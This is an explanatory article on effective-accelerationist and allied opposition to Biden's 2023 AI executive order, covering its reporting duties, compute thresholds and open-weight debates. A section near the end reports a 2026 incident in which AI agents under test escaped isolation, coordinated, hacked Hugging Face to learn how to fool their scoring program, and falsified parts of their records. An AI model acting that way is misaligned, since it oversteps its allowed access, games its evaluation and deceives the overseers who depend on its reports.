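# Effective accelerationist opposition to Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

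## What the order required and who opposed it

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Most of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. One short part required companies developing the largest AI models to report on their training plans, security and test results. Adherents of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022 and advocates advancing AI and other technology as fast as possible, attacked the order as soon as it came out. So did many investors, founders, researchers and policy analysts, some of whom had no connection with the movement. The critics objected to the regulation of computing power, thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated, and feared the order would harm open-source AI. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January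 2025.

### What developers had to report

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long, and its reporting duties for developers fit on one page. They concern what the order calls a "dual-use foundation model". The term "dual-use" is borrowed from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses.

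To count as a dual-use foundation model under Section 3(k), a model must meet several conditions. It must be trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision, in which a model learns to predict parts of the data without human labels. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health and safety. Examples include helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with such a capability meets the definition even if it has safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests.

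Under section 4.2(a), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to begin requiring information from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. A company had to describe its current and planned training, including its defences against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who owned and held the model's weights, which are its trained parameters, and how it protected them. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system, and describe what it had done to reduce the dangers they found. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, but the interim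 wording did not require them to run any.

The order also required any organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Biden based both requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute written for national defence. This gave them legal force, unlike the voluntary safety commitments his administration had obtained from AI companies earlier in 2023.

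Which models and clusters were large enough? Section 4.2(b) left that to the Secretary of Commerce, who was to define the technical conditions and update them regularly. In the meantime three compute thresholds applied, that is, amounts of computing power above which the duty to report began:

- for a model, more than 10^26 operations used in training;
- for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
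- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines housed in a single data centre and linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Such totals are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step; the order counted integer operations as well. Running at its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster exactly at the limit would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations and about seventeen minutes to pass the biological threshold. Real training runs are well below that speed, so reaching 10^26 would take weeks. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Playground AI and one of the order's angrier critics, calculated that the cluster limit was equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 16-bit precision. Samuel Hammond, an economist who welcomed the general threshold for models,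 pointed out that no company had yet trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold covered no existing model when Biden signed the order.

Section 4.2(c) of the order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train very large models. Section 4.6 dealt with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which the critics usually called "open source". It stated that publishing the weights of a dual-use model can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also substantial security risks, since users can remove the safeguards. It did not restrict the release of weights, but gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send the President a report with recommendations.

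### A duty to report, and what it was not

Much of the argument confused four different kinds of rule. A cap forbids training above a set amount of computing. A licensing rule requires official permission to do the work at all. Pre-release approval lets a company train what it likes, but an official can keep the product off the market. A reporting duty leaves all of these decisions to the company but requires it to tell the government what it is doing.

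The order imposed only reporting requirements on developers. A company could use more than 10^26 operations to train a model as long as it made the required reports, and section 4.2 gave no official the power to halt a training run or block a release, even if test results were alarming. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who favour openness in AI, sorted the policies that might affect openness into six categories and found that the order included provisions from all of them except licensing.

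People on both sides described the order differently. One critic, David Johnston, posted that the government had just limited how much mathematics Americans were allowed to do. The advocacy group Accountable Tech, which applauded the order, credited it with "premarket testing requirements" in its *Statement on President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023). A news report that the Press Herald carried in November 2023 described a plan for "testing and approval guidelines". Licensing was also under discussion that autumn. According to the same report, Microsoft's vice chair, Brad Smith, had told Congress that he supported licensing of AI by an independent government body. A reader who knew this but had not read section 4.2 could easily think that Biden's order introduced such licensing.

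Critics who predicted further regulation could point to parts of the order. The Secretary of Commerce could change the reporting thresholds without congressional approval. Section 4.3 told agencies to take steps towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for the owners of critical infrastructure. Section 4.4 commissioned a report on AI and weapons of mass destruction that was to include recommendations for "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of certain models. These provisions told officials to consider binding rules and, for critical infrastructure, to start on them. Although they imposed no cap or licensing requirement, describing the order as only paperwork somewhat understates it.

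### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, dates from May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos announced it in a post that its author later admitted was partly a joke. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2024) traces it to late-night audio conversations on Twitter during the pandemic, among engineers at large technology companies who were bored by their employers and tired of hearing that their work was harmful. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is the source of much of the concern about catastrophic risk from AI. Asparouhova found that e/acc defined its enemies more clearly than its aims, and its chief enemy was AI safety.

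Guillaume Verdon ran the account. He is a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded Extropic, a startup designing a new kind of AI chip. Few people knew he was behind the account when Biden signed the order, but Forbes named him in December 2023 (Fortune, 2023). His co-founder in the movement, who posts as Bayeslord, has stayed anonymous.

Verdon explained his reasoning that December in an interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He argued that life is matter that captures free energy and gives off heat, and that physics makes arrangements that do this well exponentially more likely than those that do it badly. The universe therefore tends towards growth, including the growth of civilisation. He concluded that this process is good and that people should keep it going. Thermodynamics does not support that last step,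 because a process can be likely without being worth helping along. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, a hostile account, treats the physics as decoration meant to impress technologists. But Verdon's politics depend less on the physics than on a second idea, that systems adapt only if they keep their variety. From this he concluded that nobody should hold concentrated control over AI. He most feared a cartel of large companies and the government, and he called for a "separation of AI and state".

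He accepted some constraints. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want them. He thought that markets would reward reliable systems faster than regulators could, and that established firms shape heavy rules to burden their rivals, a practice known as regulatory capture.

Verdon said little about the order itself, and most of it was wrong. He objected to it for "claiming that OpenSource LMs are dual-use technologies and should be government controlled", and predicted that everybody would then have to register their graphics chips with the government. Section 3(k) defines dual-use models by size and capability, and treats open and closed models alike. Section 4.6 ordered a study of open weights but did not put them under government control. Verdon recalled in the same interview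 that he had started out in a basement with about $100,000 worth of chips, which would have fallen far below the order's threshold for computing clusters. His underlying worry was that friction drives away amateurs who might later make important discoveries. That worry is reasonable, but the order's duties did not apply to amateurs.

The movement's richest ally was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 16 October 2023, two weeks before the order, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which declared a belief in "accelerationism", defined as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. The manifesto argued that intelligence solves problems and that AI could solve many common causes of death, so any slowing of AI would lead to preventable deaths, which it called "a form of murder". This argument counts against Biden's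 order only if a duty to report slows AI development, and the manifesto, written before the order, does not address that question.

Andreessen also claimed the label, posting "E/acc!" in November during the turmoil over the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, according to *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023). He had called Beff Jezos a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

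### Investors, researchers and analysts

Most of the order's public opponents were allied critics, who made similar objections without necessarily sharing Verdon's philosophy. Several came from Andreessen's own firm. His co-founder, Ben Horowitz, had discussed the manifesto with him on the firm's podcast that October, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, said in a story the Press Herald ran that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. The firm sent Biden a letter of protest, which the founders of several AI startups signed.

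Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, warned in the same story against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Asparouhova lists Tan among the technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught, which shows how blurred the movement's edges were. Doshi went further than most, promising at least $100,000 towards any lawsuit against an agency that tried to carry out the order. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, called the order premature, pessimistic and "a clear case of regulatory capture" in Hardcore Software's *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*.

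These opponents had invested in AI startups or ran companies, and they stood to lose money if compliance became expensive. That is a reason to check their claims about cost against the order's text, though it does not make the claims false. The US Chamber of Commerce and the trade group NetChoice also criticised the order, and both have some of the largest technology companies as members. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with the theory that the order favoured those companies.

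The researchers and analysts who criticised the order were not e/acc and were usually milder. Andrew Ng, who helped to found Google's AI laboratory, said he welcomed good regulation and conceded that the order was not yet stifling startups or open source, but he thought it a step in that direction. Jim Fan, a research scientist at Nvidia, wanted strict requirements for uses such as healthcare and self-driving cars and said he did not think the order "all wrong". Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, focused more on the agencies than on the thresholds. He expected the agencies to turn voluntary guidelines into a regulatory regime indirectly. In the institute's *As AI booms, fear spreads that Biden is undercutting U.S. industry*, he predicted that much of this would happen "off the books", out of public view.

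Not everyone on the accelerationist side joined the opposition. Brian Chau, a writer who shared the movement's hostility to regulating AI, read the order and found only one tangible thing in it, a de facto registry of models and data centres. He asked lawyers whether an executive order could compel anyone to comply even with that. He called limits defined in FLOP "basically fine", but worried about what else the administration might use the registry for. Jack, a poster from the image-generation company Midjourney, was blunter about fellow accelerationists, calling the e/acc reaction "totally unhinged" and observing that one report is nothing for a company spending $50 million on a single training run.

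## The objection to regulating by computing power

Most of the order's critics disliked its compute thresholds, but for different reasons. Some believed the government was rationing computation. Others expected any fixed threshold to become outdated, or small requirements to grow into large ones. Several wanted officials to regulate how people use AI, not the models themselves. A reader can accept one of these arguments and reject the others.

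### "The amount of Math"

David Johnston complained that the government had limited "the amount of Math you are allowed to do." Training a model does consist of arithmetic, since nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. But the order didn't limit how much of it anyone could do; it only required reporting.

Liz Wolfe (2023), in *Safety First*, her newsletter for Reason, quoted a better version of the complaint from Jeff Amico, who had posted that the order treated computing power, "an inherently neutral technology", as a dangerous resource. His objection does not assume that the order set a cap. It has some force against the duty to report computing clusters, which applied even to owners who had never trained a large model. But governments often collect information about neutral things. Roon, a pseudonymous poster on Twitter, pointed out that people already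 report their cars and homes.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, read the whole order and defended it, but he agreed that it laid some of the groundwork for regulating computing power. He welcomed this because he knew of no other way to slow down the most dangerous systems. The critics therefore had some basis for worrying about a limit on computing power, though they were wrong to say that Biden had already imposed one.

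### What 10^26 operations cost

At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster at the order's limit would reach 10^26 operations in nearly 12 days. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of the maximum speed, a reasonable assumption for a large run, it would take 29 days.

Converting this into chips requires choosing a number format, because a chip works much faster on short numbers than on long ones. The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds for the H100, the leading training chip of 2023. "Sparsity" is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and developers seldom use it to train large models.

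| Arithmetic | Operations per second, one H100 | H100s needed for the cluster limit | H100-hours for 10^26, at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 67 trillion | 1.5 million | 415 million |
| 16-bit | 989 trillion | 101,000 | 28 million |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 51,000 | 14 million |

In 2023, large training runs mainly used 16-bit arithmetic. A run that would take 28 million H100 hours at full speed takes 70 million at 40% of full speed. If an H100 rents for $2 to $4 an hour, the run costs $140 million to $280 million. A statement included in the California Legislature's analysis of a 2025 AI bill similarly put spending by companies at this scale in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

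Suhail Doshi's widely shared post put the order's thresholds at 50,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, 1.5 million at 32-bit, and 414 million H100-hours of training. Each number is correct under its own assumption, but the 50,000 figure is based on 16-bit arithmetic with sparsity, while the hours are based on 32-bit arithmetic. Together, they imply that 50,000 chips would need 345 days for training that would take 12 days by the order's own figures. The mistake also weakened Doshi's case by making the threshold look about 15 times further away than it was.

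The best evidence for comparing the cost of reporting with the cost of a training run is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had passed a threshold or planned to do so within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the work.

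At $200 an hour for lawyers and engineers, that is $1 million a year. Split among 15 companies, it comes to about $67,000 each, or less than 0.05% of the cheapest run above. Agencies sometimes underestimate paperwork, but even if the bureau's estimate was ten times too low, the share would still be under 0.5%. Mowshowitz worried more that requiring companies to hand over the results of their safety tests would give them a reason not to run any. He thought, though, that the embarrassment of having nothing to report would push them toward testing.

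### Today's supercomputer

Andrew Ng argued that "today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch", and Jim Fan used nearly the same words. Both meant that computing gets cheaper while a threshold set by regulation stays fixed. Small companies without compliance departments would therefore eventually cross a threshold that only the largest companies could reach in 2023.

Steven Sinofsky based his version of the objection, in Hardcore Software, on his experience as an engineer. Programmers often build in a limit that suits the machines of the day, and later have to redesign the whole system to remove it. He imagined regulators in the early years of the personal computer capping spreadsheets at 255 rows because that seemed as much as anyone could follow, when the figure only reflected the chips of the time. He also compared the thresholds to old encryption rules that restricted key length.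 He argued that such limits do not work because engineers find ways around them, and that their only lasting effect is to push innovation in an arbitrary direction. The spreadsheet comparison is weaker than it looks, because his imaginary regulators ban the larger spreadsheet, whereas Biden's order would have required its maker to report it.

The order addressed the charge of rigidity by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. But section 4.2(b) did not specify whether the updates should raise or lower them. Mowshowitz thought the threshold might have to come down, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. The clause therefore should not have reassured anyone who worried that the government would extend the rules to more and more developers.

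The bureau's one attempt at an update, the 2024 proposal, left the 10^26 threshold unchanged but altered the definition of a cluster in three ways. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would exclude some machines. It specified that operations should be counted without sparsity, which roughly doubles the number of H100s at 16-bit precision that an owner could hold before reporting. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, which would include more of them. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Hodan Omaar (2024) objected on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, to any use of computing thresholds.

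According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices follow this trend, a training run at the order's threshold, which cost between $140 million and $280 million when Biden signed it, now costs between $42 million and $85 million. At the start of 2030 it will cost between $12 million and $24 million, which a well-funded startup could pay. Prices would have to fall about 100,000-fold for the run to cost as little as a laptop, which would take until the early 2050s at this rate. Ng was right about the direction of the change, and an unchanged threshold would start to reach smaller companies around the end of this decade.

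Large companies have moved much faster, because they also buy more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The largest data centre it knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100 chips and could perform 10^26 operations in about two days at 40% of full speed.

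Forecasts of when the first model would cross the threshold were close. A 2024 study by Epoch AI, which the bureau cited in its proposal, projected that the top models would pass 10^26 that year if growth continued. Samuel Hammond had cited a forecast that the threshold might not matter until after 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data to cross the threshold was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

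Counting the models that have followed is harder, because developers often publish too little for outsiders to work out how much computing power they used. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations, but gave only two of them an estimate above the 10^26 threshold. These were Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure it called speculative. The largest training run on Epoch AI's 2026 summary page is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26. In 2025 Epoch AI projected roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators would have to handle that many models or raise the threshold.

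The developers of models with estimates above 10^26 operations include no small companies, but they do include a new one, xAI, which was less than a year old when Biden signed the order. Epoch could not confirm that any established rival reached the threshold earlier. The reporting duty would therefore have fallen on a challenger as well as on the incumbents. However, xAI spent enormous sums to reach the threshold, so its success does not show that a startup of ordinary means could have followed.

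### The ratchet

Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, wrote that the approach meant "heading toward the government regulating private individuals' computing at an exponential rate". His argument adds to Ng's the political premise that officials will keep the old threshold and enforce it against anyone who crosses it, even people with a computer at home. Nabeel Qureshi, another critic on Twitter, wrote that regulations usually start out reasonable but only ever tighten. He cited institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects in the United States. Adam Thierer similarly predicted that agencies would gradually harden voluntary guidelines.

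The order gave this argument some support. As one online commenter noticed, it brought terms such as "model weights" and computing thresholds into American government documents. Once officials have defined a class of models and set up an office that hears from their developers, adding a requirement takes much less effort than starting from nothing.

Mowshowitz granted most of this. He wrote that such things "very much do happen", often slowly, and that they are strangling much of civilisation. He would have sided with the critics on almost any other technology, but he made an exception for AI because he believed its dangers could fall on everyone alive, a premise that accelerationists reject. He also argued, without relying on that premise, that if the mere risk of later rules is a reason to oppose one request for information, it is a reason to oppose every such request, and the government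 can never learn whether it should act. His complaint that the critics offered only inaction as an alternative was unfair to Ng and Fan, who wanted regulation in a different place.

Later events partly supported both sides. The reporting duty grew at first. The bureau started with a single mandatory survey, sent to companies on 26 January 2024. By September it was proposing quarterly notices, questions that "may not be limited to" the topics in the order, and declarations for seven further quarters from companies with nothing new to report. But it never put this proposal into force. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, listed the rule as unfinished that November, and two months later Trump rescinded the order on which it rested. Wolfe had pointed out two days after Biden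 signed the order that a new president could cancel it.

California law now uses the order's computing threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047 (2024), would have covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as versions of them fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 more operations, according to the California Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower bill, SB 53, the following year. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) says the law's main requirements took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's rescinded order.

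The duties attached to the threshold are heavier than Biden's in some respects. According to the California Assembly, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model it releases. SB 53 also requires developers to report safety incidents. Qureshi could fairly count these duties as a turn of the ratchet, but Graham could not, because the legislators took precautions against reaching individuals and small firms. The fullest requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must also review the definitions each year and recommend changes. Brookings estimated that the law covers between five and eight companies, although it also stated that no model had yet passed 10^26,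 which Epoch's estimate for Grok-3 contradicts.

### Applications or models

Ng, Fan and Doshi all wanted the government to regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. Fan gave the example of a gun mounted on Spot, a four-legged robot, and controlled by two programs: a small, freely available one that recognises objects in pictures and another trained to guess people's ethnicity. The robot could be used for racist murder, but a compute threshold would miss it because it needs fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of the computing power behind a chatbot.

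The example proves that small models can be dangerous, but large ones may be dangerous too, and a government can monitor large models while also banning armed robots. Most of Biden's order dealt with applications, in fields such as healthcare, housing and criminal justice.

Hammond replied that general-purpose models do not fit a system based on uses. Their developers cannot reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do, so a regulator cannot list the dangerous uses in advance and write a rule for each. A threshold singles out only a few laboratories for closer attention, which is why he called it "the light-touch approach". Mowshowitz added that policing the uses of a general model would require checking what its users ask of it, which would mean far more surveillance than counting chips in the largest data centres. He doubted that such policing could work at all for open-weight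 models, which people run on their own machines.

Hammond's case depends on computing power being a fair guide to capability. Epoch AI calls it "a useful proxy", and for years it was a good one, but developers have since found other ways to improve their models. Language models are first pretrained to predict huge amounts of text. Companies now also spend heavily on later stages, especially on training models to reason through problems step by step. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's finding that OpenAI used less computing to pretrain GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch roughly estimates at 6.4 × 10^25 operations. On these figures, GPT-5 would have fallen below a threshold that counted only pretraining. Grok 4 would have exceeded it, having had more pretraining than any other model at the time, but according to Transformer it was not markedly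 better than GPT-5.

Regulators can close part of this gap by counting the later stages. The Federal Register text of the Commerce proposal defined training to include fine-tuning. SB 53 goes further and adds up all the computing that goes into a model, including later modifications, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Neither counts the computing a model uses while answering questions. Reasoning models often do better with more of it, so two systems with the same training total can differ considerably in ability.

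Pretraining may also become important again. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that he expected the first new pretraining run of 10^27 operations in 2027, once companies had enough chips. Still, the evidence since 2024 favours using thresholds only to decide which developers to ask for information, not to measure danger. Biden's order mostly used them this way. The computing total triggered a report, and the test results in that report were supposed to show whether the model was dangerous. Trump's 2026 order replaced the computing total with a test based on cyber capability.

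### Could anyone enforce it?

Ben Horowitz raised a more practical objection, telling Axios that a FLOP threshold was too difficult to enforce. He proposed authenticating content with a digital key that had thousands of validators, so that nobody had to trust a particular company or administration. That might help people recognise fake images, but the government could not use it to find out who was training a large model.

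His objection is weak when applied to clusters. A hundred thousand H100s need more than 100 megawatts of electricity, and the buildings that house them are visible from above. Epoch AI, a nonprofit with no legal powers, tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits.

He has a better case on training runs, because an outsider cannot see how many operations a cluster has used to train a model. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the total from the model's benchmark scores, and these estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's probable range for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations, which spans the threshold. Officials would have had to rely on the company's own count, as tax authorities rely on people to declare their income. They could have checked a doubtful count, since the Defense Production Act allows the government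 to inspect a company's records and take sworn testimony.

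## The objections about risk and open source

The reporting rules were based on the view that some AI models might be dangerous enough for the government to need to know about them. Many critics rejected that view and thought Biden had treated a new and mostly harmless technology as a weapon. They also expected the order to hurt open-source developers most, since many of them give their models away and have little money for lawyers.

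### A technology treated as a weapon

Andrew Ng objected to basing the reporting duties on the Defense Production Act. He wrote that the Act is "typically reserved for war or national emergencies" and that using it distorts AI by presenting it as a security problem. Presidents have used the Act more widely. Trump invoked it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators, Biden invoked it in 2022 during a shortage of baby formula, and the Commerce Department has long relied on it to survey whole industries. Biden's stated purpose in the Federal Register text was to secure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", which treats AI as something the country needs. Ng had more reason to complain about the label "dual-use" and about a list of dangers that starts with weapons of mass destruction.

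In Hardcore Software, Steven Sinofsky compared that list to the government's case against encryption. Until the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts to show that the government was restricting speech. Sinofsky thought any attack on open models based on the order's definitions would raise the same free-speech questions. He also thought Biden was deliberately pushing open-source advocates towards the courts.

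The comparison exaggerates what Biden did, because an encryption exporter needed permission and an AI developer only had to report. But officials did consider export law. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, carried out the study of open-weight models that the order had commissioned. NTIA's *Recommendations* named the Export Administration Act as one possible basis for restricting model weights and added that any restriction would need constitutional analysis. Sinofsky was right that a label from export law could lead to export controls. In January 2025, during Biden's last full week in office, the Commerce Department put the weights of the largest closed models under export control, but it exempted the open models that Sinofsky was defending.

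### "Guilty until proven innocent"

Sinofsky called all of section 4 a "guilty until proven innocent" view of AI. He argued that chatbots had been on the market for less than a year, so they had not yet caused any problems to regulate. He contrasted the order with Trustworthy Computing, a security programme that Microsoft began when the personal computer was about 20 years old and engineers knew from experience how it failed. If the government had required software makers to send out security updates in 1990, they could not have complied, because nobody yet had the tools to send them reliably.

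The slogan would suit a system like drug approval, in which a company must show that its product is safe before selling it, but it doesn't suit a duty to report. Sinofsky's point about timing is stronger, since officials who write standards too early may measure the wrong things. However, collecting reports is one way for a government to gain the experience he thought it lacked. In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that a compute threshold could predict how risky any single model would be, but thought the reports together could help the government understand the risks better.

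Sinofsky also argued that even poor language models could already do the things on the order's list of dangers, and so could the internet. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI had caused no problems, but it raises a good question about how much danger AI adds. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) called this added danger "marginal risk" and compared open models with closed models and older technology. The order made a similar distinction for weapons, covering models that "substantially" lower the barrier for non-experts. Katie Link of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, thought that knowledge was not the main barrier to making a biological weapon. Much of that knowledge is already online, she wrote, and the laboratory work is still slow, expensive and unpredictable.

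Ng was more concerned about talk of human extinction. In the story that the Press Herald carried, he said that he found it hard to imagine how humanity could die out, that such fears gave governments cover to regulate, and that he wished he had opposed them more forcefully. But the order does not mention extinction or artificial general intelligence. The closest it comes is the danger that a model might evade human control through deception. Most of the order covers particular uses of AI, and much of the rest covers defences against attack. Narayanan and colleagues praised the plans to have sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and to use AI to find security flaws in critical systems. They thought it was a mistake to present old dangers as AI risks, but they welcomed better defences whatever the reason.

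Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department ran the reporting system, rejected the accelerationists' approach. At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, she described a Silicon Valley attitude of "move fast and break things" and "effective acceleration", and said, "We can't embrace that with AI, it's too dangerous." Dylan Dean, a software engineer, replied in The National Interest with *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging*. He argued that if AI is that dangerous, the United States must stay ahead of China, and if it is not, the government has no reason to slow it down. His argument works against rules that would make American companies lose their lead, but a few hundred hours of paperwork a year would hardly do that. He also overlooks the possibility that an American company's own systems might be the danger.

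### What had happened by 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face. Agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and records. The researchers published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

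OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and some did so after recognising that it was outside their task. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

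Automated hacking and the use of deception to escape oversight, two of the dangers in section 3(k), had therefore appeared in some form. But the order refers to cyberattacks on "a wide range of potential targets", whereas this attack was on one company, and OpenAI had set the agents hacking problems. The incident is also no evidence about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Still, Sinofsky wanted the government to wait for real problems, and a serious one came less than three years after he wrote. The order's reporting duties would probably not have prevented the attack, but they could have given officials earlier information about what the models could do.

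### The letter to Biden

Andreessen Horowitz published its letter to Biden on 3 November 2023, four days after he signed the order. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz signed it, as did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and John Carmack, the programmer best known for the video game *Doom*. According to the Press Herald, the other signatories included Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, who tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea".

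The letter argued that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was so broad that it would cover small companies and open-source developers as well as large companies. Each would have to pay for legal advice and compliance. Google can easily afford this, but a startup may not be able to, so the rules would protect the leading companies from competition. The rules would especially burden developers who published their models' weights, and some would stop publishing them.

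The signatories had good reason to call the definition broad, because it covered models that someone could easily modify to do dangerous things. Open models are the easiest to modify because anyone can download and retrain them. NTIA later described Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mensch's company, as a dual-use foundation model. But developers had to report only above the compute thresholds, and Narayanan and colleagues noted that every open model so far was well below 10^26 operations. The letter's argument about costs therefore depended on a future Secretary lowering the threshold, or on open developers growing large enough to train models above it.

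The letter also made a false claim about safety. People who worry about AI often point out that models are "black boxes". A model runs on billions of numbers produced by training, not on rules written by engineers, and nobody can reliably trace how those numbers lead to a particular answer. The letter claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". Andreessen Horowitz made the same claim in written evidence to the British Parliament. By June 2024, both Carmack and the firm's Martin Casado had publicly acknowledged that it was false. Carmack said he had not proofread the letter.

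This was a serious mistake, because one of the main reasons for the government to ask how a model behaved in safety tests was that developers could not look inside it and confirm that it was safe. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study a model, but it does not make the model understandable. Even in 2026, METR had to infer the motives of OpenAI's agents from their messages and written reasoning. The letter's argument about compliance costs does not depend on the false claim.

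### Who shaped the order?

Garry Tan, Casado and Horowitz suspected that large AI companies wanted regulation because it would hold back their competitors. Casado said in the Press Herald story that OpenAI and Anthropic did not represent most of the people who had built the industry. Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

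The large companies had access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to Congress in May 2023, met dozens of lawmakers and argued for licensing. Supporters of open source told Axios that companies with closed models had played an outsized part in the discussion. Horowitz partly blamed his own side for this, saying, "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round". His remark suggests that investors like him had been slow to take part, not that officials had shut them out.

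None of this shows that a company wrote any part of the order. Hardcore Software makes the most specific accusation, that the compute thresholds came from people who had testified to Congress and picked numbers that would not interfere with their own plans. Sinofsky presented this as a guess and wrote "I have no idea" about where the numbers came from. His complaint about the process was fair. A bill goes through hearings and amendments that leave a public record, but an executive order is released in finished form. Outsiders cannot easily find out who influenced it, so the charge of capture is hard to prove or disprove.

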